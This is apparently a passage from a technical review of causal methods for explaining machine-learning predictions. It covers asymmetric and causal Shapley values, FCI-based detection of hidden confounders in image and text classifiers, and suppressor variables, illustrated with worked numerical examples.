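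Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use a salary example to show what goes wrong without a causal graph. A model predicts salary from age, education and seniority, and we know only that an employee has a degree. The marginal expectation draws seniority from the whole workforce, as though degrees had no influence on promotion. The conditional expectation draws both seniority and age from employees with degrees. This captures the degree's effect on seniority, but if graduates are younger than average, it also treats the degree as if it had made the employee younger. An expectation under do(education = degree) avoids both mistakes because seniority responds to the degree, while age keeps its overall distribution, since education does not affect it.

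The difference matters to anyone who acts on the explanation. If the model uses only seniority, education has a marginal value of zero. That describes the model correctly, but an employee would be wrong to conclude that a degree would not raise the predicted salary. *Causal Shapley Values* makes the same point about genetic markers, which can have strong effects through other features and still get no marginal credit.

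### Asymmetric Shapley values

One way to use causal knowledge is to restrict the orders in which features enter the Shapley calculation. Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed this in 2020. They start from the four axioms that together single out the Shapley value:

- the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction (efficiency);
- the values for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their values (linearity);
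- a feature that never adds anything gets zero (nullity);
- two features that always add the same amount get equal shares (symmetry).

Frye and colleagues give up symmetry. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information, and symmetry splits the credit equally between them. An analyst who knows which one is the cause may prefer to give it all the credit. Without symmetry, the formula becomes

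φᵢ = Σ_π w(π) · [ v(i and all features before it in π) − v(all features before i in π) ]

where π runs over the possible orders and the weights w(π) add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. The asymmetric version gives zero weight to any order in which an effect comes before its known cause, and equal weight to the rest. For v, Frye and colleagues use the conditional expectation.

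Suppose a model has two features, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ causes x₂, and its output is f = x₂. Both features have a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so there is a difference of 1 to divide between the features. Because x₁ causes x₂, the only permitted order puts x₁ first. Given x₁ = 1, the expected value of x₂ is 0.8, so x₁ gets 0.8. Learning x₂ then raises the expected prediction from 0.8 to 1, so x₂ gets 0.2, the amount by which it exceeds its expected value given x₁.

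An analyst can also put effects before causes, which would give x₂ the full 1 here. Frye and colleagues suggest a version of this for detecting discrimination. In their example, men and women apply to different university departments, and some departments are more competitive. If the choice of department is a legitimate influence on admission, the analyst reveals department first and gender second. Any remaining credit for gender suggests an influence that department choice does not account for.

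The method works with very incomplete knowledge of the graph. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They assumed only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percent of the model's accuracy. That is substantial, because the model was right 85 percent of the time and always guessing the same answer would have been right 76 percent.

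Reading this as the effect of sex also assumes that sex causes its associations with the later features. Because v is a conditional expectation, the method counts all of these associations as the influence of sex. The assumption seems fairly safe for sex, which few other features could cause. It would be riskier for education and occupation, since the method would count an association produced by a hidden common cause, such as family wealth, as an effect of education.

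### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* keeps all the orders and changes the expectation instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

On this view, an intervention changes a feature in the world, and the features it affects change too. Janzing and colleagues also use interventions, but they intervene on the model's inputs, which do not affect one another.

In the example, setting x₁ to 1 raises the expected value of x₂, and with it the prediction, from 0 to 0.8. Setting x₂ to 1 makes the prediction 1 whatever x₁ is. So x₁ adds 0.8 if it is set first and nothing if it is set second, an average of 0.4. x₂ adds 1 if it is set first and 0.2 if it is set second, an average of 0.6.

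The conditional Shapley values are also 0.4 and 0.6, because observing and setting give the same expectations in this case. The two methods would differ if the model were f = x₁. Observing x₂ = 1 would then raise the expected prediction to 0.8, but setting x₂ to 1 would leave it at 0, since x₂ does not affect x₁. The conditional method would therefore give x₂ a share of 0.4, while the causal method would give it 0.

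Each contribution also splits into two parts. Suppose the analyst has already set the features in S and now sets feature i as well.

- The direct effect is the change in the expected prediction when the model receives xᵢ but the remaining features keep the distribution they had before.
- The indirect effect is the further change when the remaining features respond to xᵢ.

The 0.4 for x₁ is entirely indirect because the model ignores x₁ itself, and the 0.6 for x₂ is entirely direct. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects.

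The three methods therefore divide the same prediction in three ways, each of which answers a different question.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | How does the output respond to each entry in the model's input? |
| Causal | 0.4 | 0.6 | How much does setting each feature in the world add to the prediction, averaged over both orders? |
| Asymmetric | 0.8 | 0.2 | How much of the prediction follows from the root cause, and how much does its effect add? |

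None of them is a direct measure of what the available actions would do. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 and letting x₂ respond increases the expected prediction by 0.8, and raising x₂ from 0 to 1 increases it by 1. The causal value of x₁ is only half of its effect, because x₂ is already fixed in half of the orders. For choosing which feature to change, the interventional expectations are a better guide than the Shapley values computed from them.

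*Causal Shapley Values* compares the methods on a model trained on real bike-rental data. It uses two days in 2012, October 10 and December 3, when the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius, which is warm for December, and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. The marginal values were nearly the same on both days and gave most weight to the temperature. The asymmetric values gave most weight to the season, which influences the weather. The causal values gave weight to both. The paper calls this the most natural explanation, citing psychological theories about how people judge causes, but includes no user study.

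A clearer argument against the asymmetric version is that its values can change abruptly. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes", and each feature is "yes" half the time. When the prediction is 1, symmetry gives each feature 1/4. If the analyst then adds an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the data and the model stay the same, but the asymmetric values jump to 0 and 1/2. The causal values stay at 1/4 each.

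### Working with a partial order

Few analysts know the complete graph. *Causal Shapley Values* therefore lets them sort the features into groups and order only the groups. For each group, the analyst also chooses between two explanations of why its members are correlated:

- A hidden common cause makes them correlated. Setting one member then leaves the others alone.
- The members influence one another. Setting one member then changes the others, and the method uses their observed distribution given that member.

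Obesity and sleep apnea could belong to either kind of group, since a genetic predisposition might cause both or each might worsen the other. The bike-rental analysis placed the long-term trend first, then two seasonal variables, then four weather variables. It treated the seasonal variables as confounded and the weather variables as influencing one another.

If all features form one group, the causal values equal the marginal values when a hidden cause explains the correlations, and the conditional values when the features influence one another. An analyst who uses marginal or conditional values to draw conclusions about the world therefore makes a strong causal assumption, perhaps without noticing. Using the partial order also requires a strong assumption, that no hidden cause acts on features in different groups.

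### Explaining the outcome itself

Causal Shapley values measure effects on the prediction Ŷ, which may differ from effects on the label Y. For the factory model that used only productivity and personnel, they would still assign credit to personnel, because changing personnel changes the prediction. If the analysis also included batch size, batch size would get credit for its influence on personnel, even though the model has no term for batch size.

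For questions about the outcome, the value function has to use Y:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

Jung and colleagues introduced the resulting do-Shapley values in 2022. Personnel would get a value of zero, because no chain of arrows leads from it to energy use.

These values explain an expected outcome, so they usually do not add up to the actual outcome in a particular case. Suppose people with a certain age, education and seniority earn 50,000 on average and one of them earns 53,000. The features cannot account for the extra 3,000. Parafita and colleagues prove that the extra amount can be attributed to a separate noise term if no hidden confounder affects the outcome and the noise is added to the effect of the direct causes.

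The original method needed a separate formula, and often separately trained models, for each set of features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one structural causal model on the data, with the graph's arrows fixed in advance. Its equations and noise terms need not match the real ones. If the graph is right and the trained model reproduces the distribution of the data exactly, every identifiable interventional quantity can be computed correctly from the model. The graph may include hidden confounders as long as the effects remain identifiable. Parafita and colleagues caution that the method is sensitive to errors in the graph.

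Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) proved in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of each single feature is identifiable. An analyst with 20 features therefore needs to check only 20 effects, rather than one for each of the more than a million possible sets of features.

Witter and colleagues also reduce the number of expectations to compute. In the chain A → B → Y, setting A has no effect on Y once B is set, so the sets {B} and {A, B} share one value. The number of distinct values ranges from roughly the number of features to the number of sets. Across 156 datasets, it was often far below the maximum. Witter and colleagues had no true graphs for these datasets, so they inferred graphs from the data and treated them as correct. Their tests show that the computation is fast and accurate for a given graph, but not that the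 explanations were right.

### Attributing along arrows and paths

Two methods from 2026 assign credit to the connections between features. One of them, described by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, intervenes on individual arrows in the causal graph. For example, an analyst can fix the value that x₁ passes to x₂ without fixing the value that x₁ passes to the model. The method computes a Shapley value for each arrow, using only orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's credit is the sum of the Shapley values of its outgoing arrows.

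In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the arrow method again gives 0.8 and 0.2. Its results differ from asymmetric values when the model also uses x₁ directly. The arrow method can measure what x₁ adds once x₂ is known, because the arrow from x₁ to the output may come last, whereas asymmetric values always put x₁ first. Sun and colleagues also object that causal Shapley values credit x₂ with influence it inherited from x₁.

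They illustrate the objection with two features. X₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus another such number, and the output is the larger of X₁ and X₂. When X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, they report causal values of 3/4 and 5/4 and arrow values of 3/2 and 1/2, so only the arrow method ranks X₁ first. But these figures use a baseline of 0, while elsewhere the paper uses the average output, which is 1 here. With a baseline of 1, the causal values are 1/4 and 3/4, and the arrow values are both 1/2. The arrow method still gives X₁ more credit than the causal method does, but it does not rank X₁ first.

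The design of the experiments also favors the arrow method. Sun and colleagues needed correct attributions to compare against, so they split each feature that has several outgoing arrows into copies, one per arrow, and computed asymmetric causal values on the new graph. On census data with six features, the arrow method's average error against this benchmark was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for causal Shapley values. But because splitting features by arrow is very close to what the method itself does, the low error mostly confirms that two versions of the same idea agree.

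Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, address the amount of computation Shapley values require. They start from integrated gradients, a method that moves the input in small steps from a baseline to the case being explained. At each step, it multiplies the change in each feature by the model's sensitivity to that feature, and it adds up the results. The causal version calculates how much of each feature's change comes from its causes and passes that part of the credit back to them. In the running example, if the baseline is x₁ = x₂ = 0, x₂ rises by 1 along the path. The rise in x₁ accounts for 0.8 of this and x₂'s own variation for 0.2, so these are the attributions of x₁ and x₂.

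The number of computations grows at most with the square of the number of features, whereas for exact Shapley values it grows exponentially, so Michiels and colleagues could test the method on simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features. They calculated how much the expected prediction changes when an intervention moves each feature from its baseline to its actual value, then checked whether the attributions ranked the features in the same order. For features with no causes in the graph, the match was nearly perfect. Causal Shapley values ranked them almost as well but took hours instead of minutes, and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse.

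In these tests, the causal methods received the true graph and the true equations linking the features. Michiels and colleagues did this deliberately, to separate the quality of the attribution from errors in estimating the equations. The results therefore show that a correct causal model of 1,000 features can be turned into useful rankings with a reasonable amount of computation, but the tests did not examine how to obtain such a model.

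A further test used real immune cells, some treated with the signaling protein interferon-β. A neural network predicted from the activity of 6,941 genes whether a cell had been treated. Michiels and colleagues took the causal graph from a curated biological database. Their method gave higher ranks than two standard methods did to transcription factors (proteins that regulate other genes) that responded to the treatment. The standard methods were better at finding genes whose activity differed between treated and untreated cells. A biologist looking for regulators might prefer the causal ranking, but the reference list of responsive regulators came from an inferred network.

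### Is a true causal model necessary?

The methods described so far use a causal graph for particular purposes, but Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that all explainable AI is "causality in disguise". Karimi sorts the field's questions into six categories, two each about the data, the model and individual decisions, and claims in two theorems that the true structural causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering them.

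The sufficiency theorem is straightforward because one can calculate what the data will look like and what any intervention will do from the equations and the distribution of all outside influences. To calculate what would have happened in a particular case, one infers the outside influences from that case, changes the feature and reruns the equations.

According to the necessity theorem, any model that differs from the true one, in even one equation or in the distribution of outside influences, must answer at least one of the six questions incorrectly. The proof defines an answer as "accurate and complete" only if it is exactly the answer the true model gives, and assumes that any two different models answer at least one of the six questions differently. Together, these premises already amount to the theorem, because a model that differs from the true one must then give at least one different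 answer, and any different answer counts as incorrect.

The assumption is also doubtful. Suppose the true model is X = U, where U is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An alternative is X = 2V, where V is also normal but has a standard deviation of 1/2. The equations and the outside influences differ, but the two models imply the same data distribution and the same results for every intervention and counterfactual. They give different answers only to questions about the "underlying factors" that depend on the scale of an unmeasured variable.

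Even if we accept the theorem, it applies to someone who wants exact answers to all six questions, and a person with one question may need much less. To find the effect of crew size on energy use in the factory, an analyst needs to know that batch size is the only confounder and that energy use does not affect crew size, but not how batches get their material properties. The models that Parafita and colleagues train are also evidence against a strong reading of necessity, because they can give correct interventional answers with the wrong equations and noise terms.

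Much of the longer proof in Karimi's appendix supports the weaker claim that a cause cannot be distinguished from a confounder using observational data alone. This is true, and it implies that answering questions about interventions in the world requires some causal knowledge, but not that it requires the entire true model.

Karimi denies that the theorems are a tautology and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best classifier possible in theory. Nobody has access to it, but it gives researchers a standard to approach. This is a reasonable defense of the definition as a goal, but it does not show that someone who wants a different kind of explanation is mistaken. Karimi also concedes that the proposal replaces one hard problem with another, and that explanations based on correlations may be enough for finding patterns or biases.

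### The cost of assuming no hidden confounders

The sufficiency theorem assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders. How restrictive this is depends on what the "true model" includes. If the model includes every hidden cause and its distribution, the assumption is unnecessary, because the model determines all the answers. But such a model includes variables for which nobody has data.

If the model includes only recorded variables, each with an independent noise term, the assumption excludes many of the cases in which explanations are most likely to mislead. In the ice cream example, a causal model that omits the weather can reproduce the correlation only by adding an arrow between sales and drownings. Karimi describes the same error in a footnote: an unmeasured common cause leads an analyst to infer a direct causal link. For such data, no model limited to recorded variables with independent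 noise gives correct answers about both the correlation and the effects of interventions.

### When the function is enough

A defender of marginal methods can reply that explaining a function requires only the function. The test for gender at the moving company, for example, needed no causal graph of the applicants' features.

Karimi's framework is compatible with much of this reply. It distinguishes the causal model of the world from the causal model of the AI system. For a neural network, the variables of the second model are the layers and outputs, and its equations are the network's computations. It contains no arrows between features such as income and education. The network's developers already have this model, but it may be far too large for anyone to understand, and Karimi argues that researchers need to group its parts into higher-level variables.

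The appendix sometimes misses this distinction. In discussing how a model transforms inputs into outputs, it warns that a hidden confounder could distort the relation between X and Y. That is a real danger when Y is an outcome in the world and the analyst has only records of it, but not when Y is the output of a program whose inputs the analyst can set.

The reply is less convincing when someone asks how to get a different decision. Suppose a lender's model uses income and savings, and a rejected applicant is considering a better-paid job. The lender can compute the model's decision for any combination of income and savings. But the higher income would probably also increase the applicant's savings, and the model contains no information about the size of that increase. Predicting the applicant's income and savings after the job change requires causal knowledge of their finances.

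## The view that explanations must allow for hidden confounders

The claim that a function can be explained using only the function itself assumes that the explanation uses the function's own inputs. The assumption holds for a lender's model that takes in income and savings, but not for an image classifier, whose inputs are pixels. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) argue that moving from pixels to high-level features introduces hidden confounders, and that an explanation method must allow for them.

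They give two reasons for using high-level features anyway. Changing one background pixel has no effect on a prediction, but photographing the same object against another background may change the prediction completely. People are also more often able to change high-level features.

### Confounding created by the choice of features

Sani and colleagues describe the process as a causal graph with four layers. The true label, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, affects high-level features, such as the findings on an X-ray. These features affect the pixels, which determine the prediction. High-level features may also affect one another, and some may have no influence on the pixels that matter to the model.

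Hidden causes can confound the effect of high-level features on a model's prediction, though not the effect of raw inputs such as pixels. Suppose pneumonia makes both fluid in the lung and a breathing tube more likely, and the model responds only to the tube. Fluid then correlates with the prediction because it shares a cause with the tube. If nobody annotated the tube, an analyst cannot adjust for it, and the correlation looks like an effect of the fluid.

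An analyst can rarely be sure that a list of high-level features is complete. The model may rely on something nobody thought to record, such as the lighting or the metal token in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. Causal Shapley values and do-Shapley values can handle some hidden confounders, but the analyst has to know where in the graph those confounders act.

### What an omission does to a Shapley value

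Sani and colleagues give an example with three high-level features. The label influences all three, and Z₂ and Z₃ also influence Z₁. The prediction is

Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂

They use marginal Shapley values, as Janzing and colleagues do, but with high-level features in place of the model's inputs. For example, suppose all three coefficients are 1, Z₁ averages 2, Z₃ averages 3, and the covariance of Z₁ and Z₃ is 1. Then Z₁Z₃ averages 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Now suppose that in a particular case Z₁ equals its average, 2.

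If the analyst sets Z₁ before Z₃, the expected product falls from 7 to 2 × 3 = 6, because setting Z₁ removes its correlation with Z₃. The other terms stay the same, so Z₁ adds −1. If the analyst has already set Z₃ to some value z₃, the expected product is 2z₃ whether or not the analyst then sets Z₁, so Z₁ adds nothing. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of Z₁ is −1/2.

Now suppose that Z₃ is missing from the list. In Sani and colleagues' calculation, Z₃ then stays at z₃ throughout, and the value of Z₁ becomes

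(z₁ − E[Z₁]) · (μ₀z₃ + μ₁) = (2 − 2) · (z₃ + 1) = 0

A feature that affects the prediction therefore appears irrelevant. The calculation is somewhat artificial, though, because an analyst with no data on Z₃ could not hold it fixed and would more realistically fit the predictions using Z₁ and Z₂ alone. In the simple case where Z₂ is unrelated to Z₁ and Z₃, and Z₃ depends linearly on Z₁, this gives Z₁ a value of −1, twice the correct one. Omitting Z₃ therefore distorts the value of Z₁ but does not necessarily hide its effect.

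### How FCI looks for hidden causes

Sani and colleagues propose to infer the graph from data with Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an algorithm from Peter Spirtes and colleagues that doesn't assume a complete list of features. FCI needs only a table of each image's annotated features and the model's prediction, so an outside auditor can use it without access to the model.

FCI starts with an edge between every two variables. It removes an edge if a statistical test finds the two variables independent, either outright or when some other recorded variables are held fixed. It then uses the pattern of independences to determine which way the remaining edges can point. Sani and colleagues add the background knowledge that the prediction does not cause any feature of the image.

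Such a pattern can rule out a hidden common cause, as an invented example shows. Suppose smoking and asbestos exposure are uncorrelated in the records, but each correlates with a shadow on the lung. If the shadow caused both, they would correlate with each other, so it must be a collider. Suppose also that smoking and asbestos exposure each correlate with the model's prediction, but that these correlations disappear among patients with the same shadow. If only a hidden cause linked the shadow to the prediction, holding the shadow fixed would create an association between smoking and the prediction. Here it removes the association instead, so the shadow must affect the prediction.

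This reasoning assumes faithfulness, which means that independences in the data reflect missing arrows in the causal graph rather than effects that happen to cancel. It also assumes that the test results are correct.

Several graphs usually fit the same independences, so FCI returns a partial ancestral graph, which shows what all these Markov equivalent graphs have in common. An arrowhead at one end of an edge means the variable there does not cause the variable at the other end, a plain end means it does, and a circle means it does in some of the graphs but not in others. For a feature Z and the prediction Ŷ, there are four possibilities.

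| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z causes the prediction, perhaps through other features |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z does not cause the prediction, but they share a hidden cause |
| Z ∘→ Ŷ | Z causes the prediction, or they share a hidden cause, or both |
| No edge | Z and the prediction are independent, at least once certain recorded features are held fixed |

A feature without an edge to the prediction may still affect it through another recorded feature. The graph also gives no effect sizes and describes the model's behavior over many images, so a patient can't learn from it why the model flagged one particular scan. When an edge is undecided, an analyst can sometimes calculate upper and lower bounds on the effect, as *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) explains.

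### A test with a known answer

Sani and colleagues first tested the method on simulated black-and-white images of bars, circles and triangles. The label made vertical and horizontal bars more likely, and a vertical bar made a horizontal one more likely. Horizontal bars and circles made triangles more likely. A neural network detected the shapes, and a logistic regression used its output to predict the label with 78 percent accuracy. The regression's coefficients imply that the classifier returned 1 only when both bars were present.

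Sani and colleagues then left the horizontal bar off the list of features. The probabilities they used imply that the classifier would return 1 for about 62 percent of images with a triangle and 22 percent of those without. Adjusting for the vertical bar does not remove the difference. Among images with a vertical bar, the figures are 93 and 65 percent. An analyst who assumed the list was complete would conclude that triangles affect the classifier.

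FCI instead correctly marked the triangle and the prediction as sharing a hidden cause. Circles make triangles more likely, so if triangles made the classifier more likely to return 1, circles would correlate with the prediction too, but they do not. Without the circle in the data, FCI would have had to leave the triangle's role undecided.

FCI did leave the vertical bar undecided, even though it is a true cause. The result for the triangle shows that something is missing from the list, but the analyst still has to discover that it is the horizontal bar. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review of the field, notes more generally that detecting confounding does not always identify the confounder. Reconstructing hidden variables takes further assumptions, for example about how they influence what is measured.

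The test clearly demonstrates the idea, but under favorable conditions. It has only four recorded variables, and one of them happens to provide the independence needed to answer the question.

### Birds and X-rays

The real images came with annotations, but nobody knows which features drive the classifiers. Sani and colleagues grouped bird species into nine classes, such as sparrows and gulls, and balanced the classes to get 3,538 images. A neural network classified 87 percent of test images correctly. Each image had 312 yes-or-no annotations. This was too many for the tests because some combinations rarely or never occur, so Sani and colleagues merged the annotations into 26 attributes, for instance by treating gray, black and brown as one color.

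They ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data and counted how often each attribute came out as a cause or possible cause of the prediction. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape had the highest counts. LIME and SHAP highlighted the bird's body in the same images, which cannot show whether the wing's shape or pattern mattered. FCI's advantage here comes mostly from the annotations. Any method that used the same 26 attributes could separate shape from pattern, though it might not separate causes from confounded features.

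The pneumonia experiment was much smaller, using 120 X-rays with pneumonia and 120 controls. Its classifier was right on about 75 percent of 55 test images. The features were seven findings that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Over 100 resamples, FCI most consistently linked three of them to the prediction: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion (a build-up of fluid). Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

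The choice of controls weakens that reassurance. Sani and colleagues drew them from images whose reports listed no findings, so none of the controls had any of the seven. In this dataset, any image with a finding therefore belongs to the pneumonia group, which is far from true in a hospital. The tests can detect this association most easily for findings that are common among the 120 pneumonia images. The three findings may have ranked highest for that reason, whether or not the classifier responds to them.

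In both experiments, the count combines definite causes with undecided edges, so a feature could be a "possible cause" in every resample without FCI ever ruling out that a hidden confounder explains the whole association. For the X-rays, the edges from the three main findings were sometimes definite and sometimes undecided. For the birds, to save computation, Sani and colleagues limited the tests to holding at most four attributes fixed. If an association disappears only when five are held fixed, the edge stays in the graph.

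The results may also depend on the settings. In a 2023 preprint, Sani and colleagues used 239 X-rays and different thresholds for the independence tests than in the version published in 2025. The preprint's text lists size, eye color and bill shape as the most stable causes for the birds, but a figure caption lists wing shape and wing pattern. The published version lists wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. It is unclear whether the thresholds changed the ranking or the preprint's text was wrong.

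Sani and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for hidden confounders everywhere may yield only weak conclusions. They do not consider this a failure, because in such cases the features and assumptions are insufficient to identify the causes. Experts can sometimes help by adding knowledge, such as that certain features cannot cause one another. Accepting weak conclusions seems reasonable for an auditor, who can investigate undecided cases further, but it is less helpful to someone who needs an answer from the data at hand.

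### Extending the method to text

In *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis*, Robeer, Bex and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that classifies Reddit comments as positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. They criticized Sani and colleagues for relying on costly human annotation, and for not checking how much of the model's behavior the features capture or how stable the graph is. They used software to calculate almost all of their own 24 features, such as the number of sentences and the number of words associated with joy.

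To check coverage, Robeer and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the network's output from the listed features alone. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored about 60 for the positive class but only 3 for the ambiguous one. A low score suggests that most of what drives the predictions is missing from the list, and the missing factors could easily include hidden confounders. A high score is less informative because confounded features can also predict the output well.

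To check stability, they compared each graph with graphs built from random samples of 80 percent of the comments. The average score was 0.988 out of 1. This score measures only whether two variables have an edge between them, not the marks at the ends of the edge, which distinguish a cause from a confounded feature. The score also counts pairs with no edge, which can keep it high when most pairs are unconnected. With 24 features and the prediction there are 300 pairs, so six changed edges would still leave a score of 0.98.

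The marks do seem less reliable than the edges. One feature, valence, measures how pleasant the words in a comment are. In a graph for the positive class, valence is a cause of the prediction, but in the graph for all four classes, it only shares a hidden cause with the prediction. The two graphs cannot both be right, since anything that changes whether the network answers "positive" also changes its answer among the four classes.

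In Sani and colleagues' graph, high-level features produce the pixels, but here the features are calculated from the text, so it is less clear what it would mean to change a comment's valence and leave the rest alone. Sani and colleagues also assume that no feature is an exact function of others, but the reading grade is calculated from the numbers of words, sentences and syllables.

### Asking people which features matter

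A person has to choose which high-level features to record. Sani and colleagues looked for a way to extract these features automatically but found no suitable technique. One method finds small edits that change an image's class, but the edited pixels do not correspond to a property that people can name and look for in other images. Other methods compress an image into numbers with no evident meaning.

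In *CHIME*, Biswas, Corti and colleagues instead asked crowd workers to name the objects, colors and shapes they saw in highlighted parts of an image, chosen because the model's output is most sensitive to them. From these annotations, they built a causal graph using either a template, in which an object affects its color and shape and all three affect the prediction, or an algorithm that infers the causal direction between two variables at a time. They then estimated each feature's effect with linear regression.

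They tested the procedure on two image classifiers that they had deliberately trained on biased data. Fifty-eight workers completed the task, producing 565 annotations of 275 images. Some of the biases showed up in the explanations. The teaspoon training images had a yellow background, and yellow was among the five strongest features for that class. Black was among the top five for dinner cutlery, which had a black background. But green was not among the top five for fish slices, although their background was green.

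The other checks gave weaker results. Biswas and colleagues tested whether a classifier was right more often on images with its five strongest features than on images with its five weakest. On average, this held in only 38 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the classifier and the type of graph. They also collected new images from the web that contained the strongest features for each class. The classifier ranked the expected class first for 34 to 41 percent of these images and in the top two for 68 to 74 percent. Random guessing among the three classes would give 33 and 67 percent.

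CHIME also offers little protection against hidden confounders. Removing the arrows into a feature from a diagram does not remove confounding from the data used to fit the regression, although Biswas and colleagues describe it as a way to exclude both observed and unobserved confounders. The template may also be wrong, since the experimenters chose the background color and the object did not cause it. Biswas and colleagues concede that the workers' features may be too few or may differ from the ones the models use. Showing workers where the model is sensitive should still make important omissions less likely, and FCI could use the resulting annotations.

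### Other corrections for confounding

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, address a related problem, in which annotated features (their "concepts") carry confounding information. They adapt two-stage regression with instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable that affects the feature of interest, shares no causes with the outcome, and influences the outcome only through that feature. The first stage uses the instrument to predict the feature, and the second uses only the predicted part, which is free of the confounder if the instrument is valid. They report that the method ranked concepts better on simulated and real data, even when the list of concepts was incomplete. According to Sani and colleagues, though, it requires access to the model's intermediate layers, which an outside auditor may not have.

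Adjusting for correlated features is simpler than accounting for hidden causes, but it cannot replace it. *MCIR* (2026) proposes a score for what a feature adds once its correlated neighbors are known. In one simulation, a hidden variable influences X₁ and X₂, and only X₁ affects the outcome. Taking X₁ into account reduces the score of X₂, as it should. The paper cautions that this adjustment neither recovers the hidden variable nor establishes causal effects. The simulation is an easy case because the hidden variable affects the outcome only through X₁. If the hidden variable also affected the outcome directly, X₂ would keep some of its score because it carries information about that variable.

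Recent methods differ in how much causal knowledge they require from the user. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses FCI because FCI allows for hidden confounders. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) can explain an existing model in terms of concepts, but it requires a causal model of those concepts and a way to translate them into inputs such as pixels. Sani and colleagues used FCI because much of this knowledge was unavailable.

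Another option is to build the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then uses only those to predict the label. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) arrange the concepts according to a model of the real causal mechanisms and report accuracy similar to that of standard models. This approach doesn't help with a model already in use, and the list of concepts can still be incomplete. *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that a bottleneck model may be less accurate than an unrestricted one when the label depends strongly on unknown concepts. A gap in accuracy is therefore a useful warning that concepts are missing, but a small gap doesn't prove that the list is complete, because a known concept may stand in for an unknown one that correlates with it.

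Analysts who can edit the images can test a concept's effect more directly. *OCCAM* (2026) removes a concept from an image and measures how the prediction changes. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, 2026) erases concepts to find the smallest sets that matter to the output. Removing a concept separates its effect from that of the features that usually accompany it, as long as the edit changes nothing else that the model uses.

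## Whether a feature unrelated to the label can be important

A model can improve its predictions by using a feature that has no association with the label. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. Marginal methods assign importance to a suppressor because the model's output depends on it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that doing so misleads people who want to check a model, make a scientific discovery or find something to change.

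### How a large breakfast can look protective

Jörg Martin and Stefan Haufe give a simple example in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In the simulated population, 15 percent of patients have diabetes, and

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. The carbohydrates eaten at breakfast average 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10. Patients with and without diabetes eat the same breakfasts, so a doctor who knows only what a patient ate should still put the risk at 15 percent.

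Breakfast becomes informative once the doctor also knows the glucose reading. Bayes' rule gives

P(diabetes | glucose, carbohydrates) = σ(0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates − 109.3))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts any number into a probability. Consider three patients who all have a reading of 130.

| Carbohydrates | Expected glucose without diabetes | Expected glucose with diabetes | Probability of diabetes |
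|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 | 133 | 99% |
| 60 | 109 | 149 | 21% |
| 100 | 125 | 165 | under 0.1% |

If a large breakfast accounts for a high glucose reading, there is little reason to suspect diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes both raise blood glucose, and holding glucose fixed creates a negative association between them, which is called collider bias. Few people would conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes, but a researcher who saw the same pattern for an unfamiliar gene might well think the gene was protective.

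Using breakfast as an input improves the model's predictions. The best possible model using glucose alone would assign a randomly chosen patient with diabetes a lower risk than a randomly chosen patient without diabetes 2.3 percent of the time. Adding breakfast reduces this to 0.2 percent.

### What the model does with the suppressor

An explanation that credits breakfast describes the function correctly. If someone changes the carbohydrate entry from 60 to 100 and leaves glucose at 130, the predicted risk drops from 21 percent to almost nothing. Giving breakfast zero credit would hide this effect.

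However, the model uses the entry to remove the effect of breakfast from its prediction. If the patient had really eaten 40 more units of carbohydrate, their glucose would have been 16 points higher, but the model would have subtracted 16 points for the larger breakfast, so the prediction would have stayed the same. Haufe and colleagues think such cases cast doubt on the idea of a model "basing its decision on" a feature.

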